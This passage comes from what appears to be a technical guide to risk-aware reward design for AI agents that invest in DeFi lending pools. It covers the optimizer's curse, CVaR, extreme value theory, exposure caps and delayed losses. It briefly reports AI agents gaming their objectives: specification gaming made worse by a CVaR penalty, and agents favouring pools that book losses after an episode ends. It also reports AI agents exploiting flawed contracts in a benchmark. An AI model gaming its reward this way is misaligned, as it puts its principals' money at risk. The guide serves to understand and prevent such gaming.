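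In 2025 the mutual collected over $5.7 million in cover fees and paid a little over $370,000 in claims, about a fifteenth of the fees, according to Nexus Mutual (2026). That ratio is not a reliable estimate of the expected loss. The ledger in Nexus Mutual's *Claims paid* shows two payouts on October 13, 2026 that came to $6.1 million, more than all the fees of 2025. They compensated holders of a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value, that had lost its peg. A year with few losses makes the risk look lower than it is, both to an insurer and to a lending agent.

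The number of claims is also a poor measure of the number of exploits. In *The Nexus Review*, Turan, Szpak and colleagues list a covered exploit in November 2025 that cost over $128 million but drew no claims, apparently because no affected depositor had bought cover.

The price of insurance cover would be an upper limit on the expected loss if the cover paid for every kind of loss and the underwriters knew the risks. In practice, cover has exclusions and a committee decides each claim, so a low price may reflect limited cover rather than low risk. If the principal buys the cover, the agent needs an estimate only for the losses it doesn't pay for. Suppose full cover on Pool B cost $4 a year. The reward could subtract that $4 instead of the $11.20, and B would earn 8%.

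A pool's yield is a weaker guide to its expected loss than the price of cover. Bundi compared the ten lending platforms with US Treasury bills, which then paid 3.70%. Seven paid less. The six without a reserve paid on average 0.54 percentage points more than Treasury bills, almost exactly their expected loss of 0.55 points, but individual platforms ranged from 0.79 points below the Treasury rate to 2.57 above it. An agent that treated each platform's yield above the Treasury rate as its expected loss would calculate a negative chance of a hack for several of them.

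### Why past rates may not fit the next pool

Pools differ, and no single pool has had enough exploits to measure its own rate. Bundi therefore assumes that all lending pools share one loss process and that events strike them in proportion to their deposits. Taken literally, this would mean around six events a year at Aave, which held $11.85 billion. The assumption is a reasonable way to divide a sector's losses, but it is little help in estimating how often any one pool collapses. Bundi acknowledges that larger or more complex platforms may carry more risk per dollar.

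An audit, an outside review of a program's code, might help tell pools apart. Halborn found that 20% of the hacked protocols in its sample had been audited, while IT-Online reports a figure of 66% from the analytics firm Sentora. Neither figure shows how much an audit helps unless one also knows what share of all protocols have one. Using Halborn's figure, audited protocols are hacked as often as the rest if 20% of all protocols have an audit, but at a sixth of the rate if 60% do. Audits also do nothing about dishonest insiders, and Bundi attributes 26% of lending losses to insiders and configuration mistakes together.

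The history of the pools open today understates the danger, because most pools that suffered an exploit are no longer among them. In a sample of 59 past hacks, DefiLlama found that the vast majority of protocols kept less than 10% of their earlier deposits. A designer who studies only the surviving pools could estimate p at zero even if many others had failed. A list of incidents avoids this error because it includes the pools that failed. Long survival is still some evidence of safety, but samczsun, in *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*, points to Yearn and Balancer V2, two long-running protocols that were hacked anyway.

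### AI and the rate of exploits

Past rates also come mostly from years when finding a flaw took a skilled person's time. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 200 real cases of flawed contracts. The agents attacked isolated copies of the blockchain as it stood before each theft. An agent's score for each case was its profit as a percentage of the original attacker's, capped at 100%. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged 43.7% at a cost of $2.39 a case. GPT-5.2 had scored 17.5% with the same supporting software.

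The agents were told which function contained the flaw, so the score measures their skill at exploiting a known flaw. In a separate test of finding and classifying the flaw, the best score was 37.5%. The training data may also have included accounts of some of these thefts. But stronger models have come out since, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now.

Cheap attack attempts matter most for small pools. A pool holding $20,000 may have avoided exploits partly because an attack would take an expert several days and not be worth the effort. When an attempt costs only a few dollars, the pool's small size no longer protects it.

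AI can also help defenders, but the best score for fixing a flaw in a contract without breaking its normal uses was only about 24%. Only 94 of the benchmark's 541 contracts were suitable for that test, partly because many of the others can't be changed once they are on the blockchain.

The security firm Blockaid verified 212 incidents in the first half of 2026, about 3.4 times as many as in all of 2025, according to Unchained (2026). It is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. Protos notes that AI tools help researchers notice thefts as well as helping thieves commit them, so better detection may explain part of the increase. Neither of the two largest thefts of April 2026 came from a flaw in a contract's code.

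A designer can test how much this uncertainty matters by multiplying the charge. If the risk at a large lending platform tripled, a charge of 0.5% would become 1.5%. That is much smaller than the 7-point gap between Pools A and B, but more than the extra yield over Treasury bills at nine of Bundi's ten platforms.

### Choosing the pool that looks safest

Suppose a designer has estimated p for 20 pools that all pay 12% and have a true p of 10%. The estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Since the yields are equal, the agent chooses the pool with the lowest estimate. The lowest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen pool's estimate is on average about 3.7 points too low.

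| Pools to choose from | Average error in the lowest estimate | Return the chosen pool seems to offer | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | −2.3 points | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 20 | −3.7 points | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| 100 | −5.0 points | 6.4% | 0.8% |

With 20 pools, the best-looking one seems about as good as Pool A. With 100, the best-looking one seems better, so the agent leaves Pool A for it, even though it is no safer than the other 99. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and a better search makes it worse. It is the same as the lucky-winner problem from strategy selection, except that the luck is in the estimates of p.

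The errors can be systematic. If the charge is lower for audited pools, the agent will favour pools with the cheapest qualifying audit, and operators who want its deposits have a reason to buy that audit.

### Correcting for the choice

One correction is to shrink each estimate towards a common rate:

adjusted estimate = common rate + w × (pool's estimate − common rate)

The weight w is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true probabilities across pools and σ is the standard deviation of the estimation error. In the example the pools don't differ, so τ and w are both zero, every pool gets a p of 10%, and the error disappears. If τ were 2 percentage points, the same as σ, then w would be one half. The lowest of 20 raw estimates would be about 5.3 points below the common rate. The adjusted estimate would be 2.6 points below it, and so, on average, would that pool's true p.

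Insurers use this method, called credibility theory, for customers with short records. Bundi uses its extreme form, giving each pool the sector's loss process and adjusting only for the pool's size.

However, shrinkage can hide real differences in risk between pools. If Pool B received the 0.6% charge of a large lending platform, it would appear to earn 11.4% after the charge. An agent facing equal charges picks the highest yield, and some yields are high because other depositors have noticed a danger. The common rate should therefore come from pools with similar yields, even though a smaller group contains fewer exploits to learn from.

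Another correction is to charge for the upper end of the plausible range. Adding 1.64 standard deviations, or 3.3 points, gives a 95% upper bound for a single pool. This margin reduces the average shortfall for the best-looking of 20 pools from 3.7 points to about 0.4. To remove the rest, the margin has to grow with the number of pools.

If every estimate is equally uncertain, the margin doesn't change which risky pool ranks first, only how that pool compares with Pool A. When uncertainty differs, the margin can also change the ranking. A new pool estimated at 6%, give or take 4 points, would be charged at 12.6%, while an older one estimated at 8%, give or take 1 point, would be charged at 9.6%. The new pool's charge can fall as its public record grows.

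The margin can make the agent pass up a better pool. If a pool like B really had a p of 4%, it would return 7.5%, but with the 3.3-point margin it would seem to return only 3.8%, so the agent would stay in Pool A and give up 2.5% a year. Bounds that use only a pool's own history would rule out almost every pool, since even 30 clean pool-years leave an upper bound of 9.5%. It makes more sense to shrink the estimate first and then add a margin for the remaining uncertainty.

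A designer can also make the charge per dollar rise with the share of the money in one pool. This encourages the agent to spread its money, which makes it less dependent on the single luckiest estimate. If the agent in the example divides its money among the five best-looking pools, the average error falls from 3.7 points to 2.4. With ten pools it falls to 1.5, and with all 20 it is zero. Expected loss alone gives no reason for a rising charge, because doubling the deposit only doubles the expected loss. A fixed limit on each pool also spreads the money, but it ignores how attractive the pool is.

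The charge has to measure concentration by what the pools share, since several pools may run the same code. In 2025 a flaw in Balancer V2 cost $128 million across six networks at once, according to Immunefi. Pools can also depend on each other's assets. Immunefi describes how the stablecoin deUSD lost more than 97% of its value in November 2025 after about 65% of its collateral had gone to a single firm, Stream Finance. An agent that held deUSD and also lent to Stream would have had two positions with largely the same risk.

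## Is it enough to penalise large losses more heavily?

An expected-loss charge corrects the average return an agent learns, but it doesn't make the agent cautious. If p for Pool B were 2% instead of 10%, the charge would be $2.24 and B's expected return would be 9.76%, well above Pool A's 5%. An agent that maximizes expected return would put all its money in B and lose everything about once in 50 years. Many principals would accept a lower average return to avoid that, a preference economists call risk aversion.

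A designer can make an agent risk-averse by giving large losses extra weight in its objective. Without a good estimate of p, even a heavy weight does not keep the agent out of Pool B, because the weight applies to the losses the agent has learned to predict, and an agent that has never experienced an exploit predicts no losses from one.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Finance has two common measures of large losses. The 95% value at risk is the outcome that separates the worst 5% of outcomes from the rest. The 95% conditional value at risk (CVaR), or expected shortfall, is the average of that worst 5%.

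Suppose a position gains $12 in 99% of years and loses $100 in the other 1%. The worst 5% of years then consist of the 1% with the loss and another 4% with the usual gain. The outcome at the edge is a gain of $12, so that is the 95% value at risk, and it would be the same if the rare loss were a million dollars. CVaR does include the loss:

95% CVaR = (1% × −$100 + 4% × $12) / 5% = −$10.40

Both figures use the true probabilities, which an agent has to estimate from a sample. In a sample of 200 years, the estimate of CVaR depends heavily on how many times the loss happens to appear.

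| Losses in 200 years | Chance of such a sample | Estimated 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | Gain of $12 |
| 1 | 27% | Gain of $0.80 |
| 2 | 27% | Loss of $10.40 |
| 3 or more | 32% | Loss of $21.60 or worse |

In 13% of samples, both measures equal the ordinary gain of $12, so neither indicates any risk. In 40% of samples, the estimated CVaR is a gain.

When p is below 5%, the 95% CVaR of such a position is its average return with p multiplied by 20. Here that means a 20% chance of losing $100 and an 80% chance of gaining $12, which again gives −$10.40. At the 99.9% level, the multiplier is 1,000. An agent that knew p and compared the two pools by 95% CVaR would be very cautious, choosing B only if p were below 0.31%. But if the agent estimates p as zero, multiplying it by 20 or 1,000 makes no difference, and the agent chooses B.

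CVaR is also harder to train on than an average, because an agent that learns from the worst 5% of its simulated episodes discards the other 95%. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) describe a resulting trap that they call blindness to success. Suppose an agent picks Pool B in 95% of simulated years and p is 10%. It loses everything in 9.5% of years, so the worst 5% are all total losses. If it tries A slightly more often, the worst 5% are still all total losses, and the agent gets no sign that A was better. It has to cut its use of B to about half of the simulated years before its CVaR improves. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the wider the band of equally bad outcomes, the less likely the agent is to escape the trap.

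*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) proposes adding a second objective based on the quantile where the tail of bad outcomes begins. Every episode helps to estimate that quantile, so the agent can learn from its successes too. In tests, this method needed much less data than plain CVaR training and sometimes found cautious policies where other methods failed. Putting more weight on bad outcomes can also cause other problems. In one trading experiment, a CVaR penalty made specification gaming worse.

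### Extrapolating from moderate losses

The far tail of a sample contains very few observations. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, trained agents on the worst 0.2% of outcomes. With 2,000 simulated episodes per update, that is four episodes, and one unusual episode can change their average a great deal.

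Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, offers a way to use more of the data. For a wide range of distributions, losses above a high threshold follow roughly the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. If a loss exceeds the threshold, then

chance that the excess is larger than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of the excess, and ξ is a tail index like the one Bundi estimated for DeFi losses, with higher values for heavier tails. Davar and colleagues estimate CVaR from this curve in four steps:

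1. Choose a threshold, u, that a moderate number of losses exceed.
2. Subtract u from each of those losses to get the excesses.
3. Find the σ and ξ that fit the excesses best.
4. Use the curve to calculate the average loss in the far tail.

The last step uses the formula

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

where s is the share of losses above u divided by the share in the tail of interest. Suppose 100 of 2,000 episodes lose more than $20, and their excesses average $10 with a standard deviation of about $14. A curve with σ = 7.5 and ξ = 0.25 has the same average and spread. For the worst 0.2% of episodes, s is 5% / 0.2% = 25, and the CVaR comes to about $79. The estimate rests on 100 losses instead of four.

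The estimate also depends on the threshold u. If u is too low, the losses above it may not follow the curve, and if u is too high, there are too few of them to fit it. Davar and colleagues' program tests the fit at 20 candidate thresholds. If none gives an acceptable fit, it averages the worst losses in the sample instead.

In their simplest experiment, this method found the best policy faster than plain averaging did, and by a wider margin when the tail was heavier. But they drew the losses from a generalised Pareto distribution, so the curve was certain to fit. The method could also handle only policies with a few adjustable numbers, because it had to run a new set of simulations for each one.

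*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) removed that restriction by calculating how the estimated CVaR changes with all of a neural network's parameters at once. The method was tested on an agent that had sold a call option, which obliges the seller to pay the amount by which a stock ends above a set price, in this case $140. The stock began at $100. Each day for 63 trading days, the agent chose how much of the stock to hold to offset what it might owe. The simulated price usually moved in small steps, but about once in ten years it jumped, typically by around 50%.

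They trained two agents to minimize CVaR at the 99.9% level, using the same network and price paths. One agent estimated CVaR by averaging the worst losses in the sample, while the other used the fitted curve. The hedging error in the table is what the agent still owed at the end after counting its trading profits, so a negative error is a gain.

| Test | Plain averaging | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
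| Ordinary paths, mean error | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, mean error | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, median error | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| Extreme paths, largest error | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The ordinary test used 100,000 new paths. For the extreme test, Pérez Mendoza and Godin kept simulating until they had 3,000 paths on which the option's payoff was in the top 0.1%. The fitted curve did better on extreme paths whether the agents had trained on 50,000 paths or 400,000. Training on more paths did not clearly help either agent.

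The difference of 7.46 on extreme paths is large, but it changes the overall average by less than 0.01 because only one path in a thousand is extreme. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in risk across all paths. The extreme paths may still matter most to a principal who fears ruin.

### Why an exploit defeats extrapolation

The simulator in that experiment produced jumps of many sizes. An agent could learn about 80% jumps from 30% jumps because the same process generates both. An exploit of Pool B always takes everything, so there are no milder exploits to learn from.

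If the record is clean, it has no losses above any threshold, so there is no curve to fit. If the simulator includes exploits, each one costs exactly $100, so the excesses have zero variance, and matching the curve to them requires dividing by that variance. A curve would add nothing anyway, because the size of the loss is already known and only its frequency is uncertain.

A real pool may also have a record of small losses, for example from borrowers whose collateral fell in price too quickly. A designer could fit a curve to those losses and extrapolate to a much larger price fall, but the curve would reveal little about the kind of theft White describes in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*. The attacker forged a price update so that Hydration, a blockchain for DeFi, valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars, and then borrowed against it. Ordinary loan losses depend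 on how far prices fall, so they contain no information about whether someone can forge a price.

Davar and colleagues acknowledge that the worst outcomes may be missing from the data because they have not happened yet. Their method can extrapolate to losses larger than any on record, but it can't add a cause of loss that is absent from the data.

Exploits vary in size across a whole sector, so an insurer could use a fitted tail to estimate how large the next one might be. But the version for neural networks works only for ξ below one half, and it lowers any higher estimate to just under that value. Bundi's estimate of ξ for DeFi lending losses was 0.75, so the method would underestimate the probability of very large losses.

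### Logarithmic and exponential utility

A designer can also express risk aversion by giving the agent a utility function, which converts each amount of money into a measure of how much the principal values it. With logarithmic utility, the agent maximizes the average logarithm of wealth. Going from $100 to $50 then hurts as much as going from $100 to $200 helps, and ending with nothing is infinitely bad.

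Suppose the agent puts a share f of each dollar in Pool B and the rest in A. The dollar becomes 1.05 + 0.07f in a clean year and 1.05 × (1 − f) after an exploit. The agent therefore maximizes

(1 − p) × ln(1.05 + 0.07f) + p × ln(1.05 × (1 − f))

The best share of wealth to put in B is f = 1 − 16p, or zero if that is negative. At p = 2%, the agent puts 68% in B, and at p = 10% it puts nothing there. The share reaches zero at p = 6.25%, where the two pools have equal expected returns.

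Logarithmic utility makes the agent less sensitive to errors in p near that point, because the share falls gradually instead of dropping from 100% to zero. But each percentage point of error in p still moves 16% of the money. If the agent estimates p at zero, the formula puts everything in B, because the infinite penalty for ruin has no effect when the estimated probability of ruin is zero.

Logarithmic utility fits easily into ordinary reinforcement learning, because the designer can set each step's reward to the logarithm of the ratio of the new balance to the old one. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the logarithm of total growth. A total loss would produce an infinite penalty, so the designer has to cap the penalty at a finite value, and the choice of cap affects how cautious the agent becomes.

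Exponential utility has an adjustable degree of caution. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, write the objective as

(1/β) × ln E[e^(βR)]

where R is the total return and E is the average over possible outcomes. The result is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that the agent would value as highly as the gamble. A negative β makes the agent risk-averse, a positive one makes it seek risk, and as β approaches zero the formula approaches the ordinary average.

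For small β, the certainty equivalent is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so designers sometimes penalize variance instead. This shortcut can fail badly for rare losses because variance does not capture how lopsided the risk is. If β is −0.02 per dollar and p is 2%, $100 in Pool B has a mean of $9.76 and a variance of about 246. The approximation gives $7.30, above Pool A's $5, but the exact certainty equivalent is $4.24, below Pool A's.

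With the exact formula, the best deposit in B is about $53. Exponential utility, unlike logarithmic utility, gives the same dollar amount whether the agent has $100 or $1,000, so the designer has to rescale β as the fund grows.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues prefer exponential utility to CVaR partly because CVaR can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose a coin toss in the first year turns $100 into either $200 or $50, and p is 2%. Before the toss, an agent using CVaR can plan to put $100 in Pool B if it wins the $200. An exploit would still leave $105 in Pool A, so the worst 5% of all outcomes come from losing the toss, and the deposit in B doesn't affect them. When the agent recalculates CVaR after winning, an exploit is among the worst remaining outcomes, so it no longer chooses B.

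Their learning method avoids this by calculating a certainty equivalent at every step from the immediate reward and the certainty equivalent of what follows. They prove that this calculation has a single solution and that repeatedly improving the policy reaches it. This objective isn't quite the same as applying the formula once to the total return, but the gap shrinks as β approaches zero.

If the simulator contains no exploits, however, Pool B's certainty equivalent is $12 for every β, however cautious.

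### Limiting how much the agent can lose

A principal who can't estimate p can still limit how much money the agent puts in Pool B. With a 10% cap on $100 of capital, an exploit takes at most a $10 deposit and its interest, whatever p is. The table compares the cap with other ways of dividing the money.

| Share in Pool B | Expected return if p = 2% | Expected return if p = 10% | Left from $100 after an exploit |
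|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.8% | 0.8% | $0 |
| 68% | 8.2% | 2.1% | $33.60 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 4.6% | $94.50 |
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | $105 |

If p is really 2%, the cap lowers expected return by about 2.8% of capital a year compared with the 68% share that maximizes expected logarithmic utility. Some of that extra return only compensates for the extra risk. The cap lowers long-run growth, which logarithmic utility maximizes, by about 1.7 percentage points a year. If the designer believes that p is 2% but it is actually 10%, the 68% share shrinks the fund by about 2.5% a year in the long run, while the capped portfolio grows by about 4.5%.

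The right cap depends on how large a loss the principal can survive. A fund that has to close if it falls below $80 could put up to about $24 of its $100 in B, because the other $76 would grow to $80 in A. To calculate the cap, the principal needs to know how much an exploit could take, but not p.

Bank regulators use the same reasoning. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, requires banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Its *Large exposures* standard explains that these requirements assume a bank has spread its money over infinitely many small positions, so they don't protect it from the sudden failure of one large borrower. To provide that protection, BIS's *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* separately limits a bank's total lending to any single borrower or counterparty to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mainly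 shareholders' money.

Banks have to treat counterparties that would probably fail together as one. They must check, for example, whether two borrowers rely on the same main source of funding, or whether one has guaranteed so much of the other's debt that a claim on the guarantee would probably bankrupt the guarantor. A cap on a trading agent should likewise treat pools that share code or collateral as one. A principal might also lower the cap after a loss, though that changes the agent's incentives as well as its exposure.

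### Constraints inside the learning problem

Researchers usually express limits as a constrained decision process. The agent receives both a reward and a cost at each step, and the designer sets a ceiling, d, for the cost. As Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

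where J_R is the expected total reward and J_C is the expected total cost, both discounted.

The constraint depends on p if the designer defines cost as money lost to exploits. With a ceiling of $2 a year, it allows a deposit of about $89 in Pool B if p is 2%, and about $18 if p is 10%. An agent that estimates p at zero faces no limit. If the designer instead defines cost as the share of money in B, the constraint doesn't depend on p. The agent can read that share from its own balances, so a record without exploits can't distort it.

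Individual losses can also far exceed the ceiling while the expected cost stays below it. With $89 in B and p at 2%, an exploit costs $100 including interest, 50 times the ceiling. Gao and colleagues therefore add a safety margin to the expected cost, using a generalised Pareto curve fitted to the highest costs, and replay extreme episodes more often in training. They report far fewer violations than methods that limit only the average. The margin is still based on costs the agent has already experienced, so this method has the same difficulty with exploits as the hedging method.

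A limit on average exposure has a similar loophole. Suppose an agent can use only one pool at a time and must keep no more than 10% of its money in B on average. It can comply by putting all its money in B in one year out of ten, chosen at random. The best policy for a constrained problem often randomizes like this. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses this to show why folding a constraint into a single fixed reward usually fails, since an ordinary decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomize. The cap has to hold at every step to bound the loss from one exploit.

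*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers whether every goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward, and discusses constraints and risk aversion as two challenges to that idea. In one of its examples, an agent with a large enough penalty on variance does best by choosing whichever action leads to the opposite of its previous reward, so that the two cancel. No reward that depends only on the current state and action would produce this behaviour, because the best action depends on the previous reward.

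Limiting CVaR instead of exposure can fail too. A position that gains $12 in 99.9% of years and loses $100 in 0.1% has a 95% CVaR equal to a gain of $9.76. If the position is a thousand times larger, its CVaR is a gain of $9,760, but it can lose $100,000. A rule that caps the CVaR loss would therefore never stop the agent from enlarging the position. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) traces the weakness of such limits to the way the risk measure scales in proportion to position size.

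Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, studied traders who care little about further losses once a loss is large. They found that limits on value at risk or CVaR are ineffective against such traders, but that a limit based on a risk-averse utility function can restrain them, even if the function is only mildly risk-averse. The result for value at risk and CVaR assumes an idealized market in which the trader can construct almost any pattern of gains and losses. According to *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020), which builds on that work, a trader can reach the same maximum expected utility with a value at risk or CVaR limit as without one. This holds for a limit on the portfolio's final value, and the paper argues for limits that apply throughout the trading period.

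### When a limit beats a price

The expected-loss charge is a price on risk, and a small change in that price can abruptly change how an agent allocates its money. Suppose Pool B pays 7 cents more per dollar than Pool A. An agent that maximizes expected return will put everything in B if the designer charges 6.9 cents for each dollar there, and nothing if the charge is 7.1 cents, so no fixed charge per dollar will reliably produce a 10% share in B.

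Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same objection to fixed penalties in deep learning. One of their examples is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below a chosen level. Adding a penalty proportional to sin(x) always pushes the solution to one end of the range. With a small penalty, sin(x) exceeds the limit, and with a large one, it falls much further below the limit than it needs to.

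Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero, and a systematic search for the right penalty took seven full training runs. They also point out that a developer can weaken a requirement by lowering its penalty, which looks like routine tuning and is much easier to overlook than raising a cap from 10% to 20%.

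One alternative is to adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit. For the two pools, the charge could oscillate around 7 cents while the agent switches between A and B. In the cosine example, Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer only when they damped these adjustments strongly enough. A cap on deposits doesn't require finding the right penalty, because software outside the agent can reject any order that would exceed the cap.

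Economists have a more general answer to when a limit is better than a price. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considered a planner who has to choose one or the other before knowing exactly what compliance will cost. In the two-pool example, the quantity to control is the money the agent keeps out of Pool B. Its cost is the interest forgone, and its benefit is the harm avoided. Near the best quantity, the advantage of using a price is approximately

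v × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here v is the variance of the planner's error about the cost of one more unit, c is how quickly that cost rises as the quantity grows, and b is how quickly the benefit of one more unit falls. A price is better than a limit when c is larger than b, and worse when c is smaller.

For the two pools, c is close to zero because every dollar kept out of B forgoes the same 7 cents. If a large loss would close the fund, b is high because the first dollars kept out of B prevent ruin and later ones matter much less. Both conditions favour a limit. Weitzman notes that when the cost of each extra unit is nearly constant, the smallest mistake in the price leads to far too much or far too little of the quantity.

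Uncertainty about the benefit drops out of the formula because it harms both methods about equally, so not knowing p does not by itself make a limit better. But Weitzman adds that the case for a limit is stronger when costs and benefits tend to rise together, as they probably do here. Suppose Pool B raises its yield because other depositors have noticed a danger and left. Keeping money out of B now costs more interest but also prevents more harm. With a fixed charge, the agent would move money into B just when the danger is greater, whereas a limit would hold it back.

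A charge is better when each position is small and the harm is roughly proportional to the loss. A fund that puts 1% of its capital in each of a hundred pools can survive any single exploit, so it mainly needs to choose pools that pay enough for their risk. Charges also work well when a principal runs many agents with different opportunities. Weitzman shows that a common price leads producers with low costs to do more and those with high costs to do less, without the planner having to know which producers have low costs.

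Many funds need both caps and an expected-loss charge. Suppose the agent's reward counts only interest and there are ten pools like B, each with a 10% cap and an independent 10% chance of an exploit each year. The agent can put $10 in each pool without breaking a cap. No single exploit would take more than about a tenth of its money, but there is a 65% chance of at least one exploit a year, and the agent's expected return is only 0.8%. An accurate expected-loss charge would keep the agent in Pool A.

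## What changes when the loss comes long after the decision?

An agent that deposits in a failing pool may earn interest for months before the pool writes off any loans. Even if the reward subtracts the whole loss on the day of the write-off, the deposit decision may receive little or none of the penalty. Discounting shrinks a late loss, and truncation removes it if the training episode has already ended. If the loss arrives before the episode ends, training also attributes it to every decision made since the deposit, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

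Suppose the danger in Pool B is bad debt instead of an exploit. B still pays $12 on a $100 deposit over the year, and the depositor still has a 10% chance of losing all $112, but the pool does not write off the bad loans until month 18. Ignoring interest after the first year, B's expected return is still 80 cents and Pool A's is still $5.

### Discounting

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss of 100 that arrives 1,000 steps later weighs 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004. A thousand steps is almost three years for an agent that acts once a day and about six weeks for one that acts every hour. For the hourly agent, the write-off in month 18 is about 13,000 steps away and has practically no weight.

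A discount factor of 0.99 per hour makes a dollar tomorrow worth 79 cents today, but no principal discounts money that steeply. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) describes discounting as computationally convenient but points out that it gives actions close to a reward a stronger learning signal, whether or not they caused the reward. A designer could instead calculate the factor from the principal's real interest rate. At 5% a year, the hourly factor is 0.9999944, and a loss of 100 that arrives 1,000 hours later counts as 99.4. But the agent then has to estimate a sum over many thousands of steps, and the noise in all of them slows learning.

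### Truncation

Designers usually divide training into episodes of limited length. If an episode lasts 12 months, a loss in month 18 doesn't affect the agent's total reward, whatever the discount factor. Some learning methods add an estimate of the final state's future value when they cut an episode short. But if every episode ends at month 12, that estimate comes from data that doesn't include the later losses.

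A fixed ending also favours pools that report their losses late. If two pools are equally bad, but one writes off its loans in month 11 and the other in month 13, after the episode has ended, the agent will learn to prefer the second. It may exploit the ending in other ways, such as by postponing all its trades to the last step.

### Why DeFi losses can appear late

A lending pool can have bad debt even while a loan is smaller than its collateral, because whoever liquidates the loan takes a bonus. If a borrower owes $98 against collateral worth $100 and the bonus is 5%, a liquidator can take all the collateral by repaying $95.24. Nobody then has a reason to repay the remaining $2.76. *Bad Debt*, part of the lending platform Morpho's documentation, calls this shortfall unrealized before the liquidation and realized afterwards.

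The software determines when depositors see a realized loss. In version 1.0 of Morpho's vaults, which lend out pooled deposits, all lenders share the loss immediately. In other designs, bad debt typically stays in the market until someone pays it down, according to Morpho. Morpho removed automatic loss recognition from version 1.1, and its *Managing Bad Debt* describes adding money to a version 1.1 vault so that lenders don't get stuck in a liquidity shortage. The same loss could therefore appear months apart in two vaults with identical loans, and an agent that compared their past returns would favour the vault where it appeared later.

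Recognizing losses promptly can add noise to the reward. *Security Considerations When Integrating ERC-4626 Vaults* notes that some losses are temporary, but that users who withdraw before the recovery make them permanent. During a temporary loss, a reward based on the vault's share price would fall and then recover.

The theft through KelpDAO's bridge in April 2026 left large loans outstanding for weeks. *When the Peg Breaks* (2026), a study of losses from tokens that fell below their intended value, identifies seven addresses that borrowed $194.9 million against rsETH tokens created with a forged message. Aave's incident report, cited in *Bottlenecked* (2026), is dated April 20. The liquidation came 16 days later, on May 6, and seized 89,567 rsETH but repaid none of the debt. An agent that acts hourly and uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step would give a loss 16 days away about 2% of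 its full weight.

Depositors may also discover a loss only when they try to withdraw, since a pool can pay them only from money it hasn't lent out. If a pool with $100 million in deposits has lent out $50 million, and $10 million of that will never be repaid, each depositor loses 10% when all share the loss. If the holders of half the deposits withdraw first at full value, the rest lose 20% and have to wait for borrowers to repay. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) argues that public ledgers make such runs sharper, because all depositors see the same information. If an agent's reward is its stated balance, the reward would not fall when withdrawals stopped.

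### Which decision was to blame?

Even if the write-off reaches the agent at full weight, the agent still has to connect it to a deposit made 18 months earlier. The simplest form of temporal-difference learning passes the information back one step per episode. With a learning rate of 0.1, a $100 loss lowers the estimate for the state just before it by $10. The estimate for the state before that doesn't change until the next episode, when it falls by $1. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates such methods need to correct their estimates grows exponentially with the delay.

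Monte Carlo learning avoids this lag by scoring each decision on everything the agent earned afterwards, including the results of unrelated trades. If the agent makes 200 such trades before the write-off, each with a standard deviation of $5, they add noise with a standard deviation of about $71. Separating B from A then takes about 1,390 simulated years, compared with about 256 when the exploit was the only source of noise.

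Agents built on language models face the same problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. A common training method gives every action in an episode equal credit, so the dozens of correct actions after a wrong tool call at turn 3 get the same penalty as the call itself.

Xia and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feedback for trading agents. Immediate execution feedback includes slippage, rejected orders and how well an order was filled. Delayed portfolio feedback includes profit, turnover and drawdown, the fall from a portfolio's highest value. They recommend that researchers report which kind an agent optimizes and over what period. A deposit in Pool B would get excellent execution feedback, and its portfolio feedback would also look good until month 18. Xia and colleagues also warn that agents that improve by criticizing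 their own results rely on fairly prompt feedback. If such an agent reviewed its deposit in month 3, it would probably record B as a success.

### Moving the loss back to its cause

RUDDER tries to solve credit assignment by moving rewards to the steps that caused them. It trains a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier steps, to predict an episode's total return after every step. The reward for each step is the change in that prediction. A final correction makes up for any error in the prediction, so the episode's total reward stays the same.

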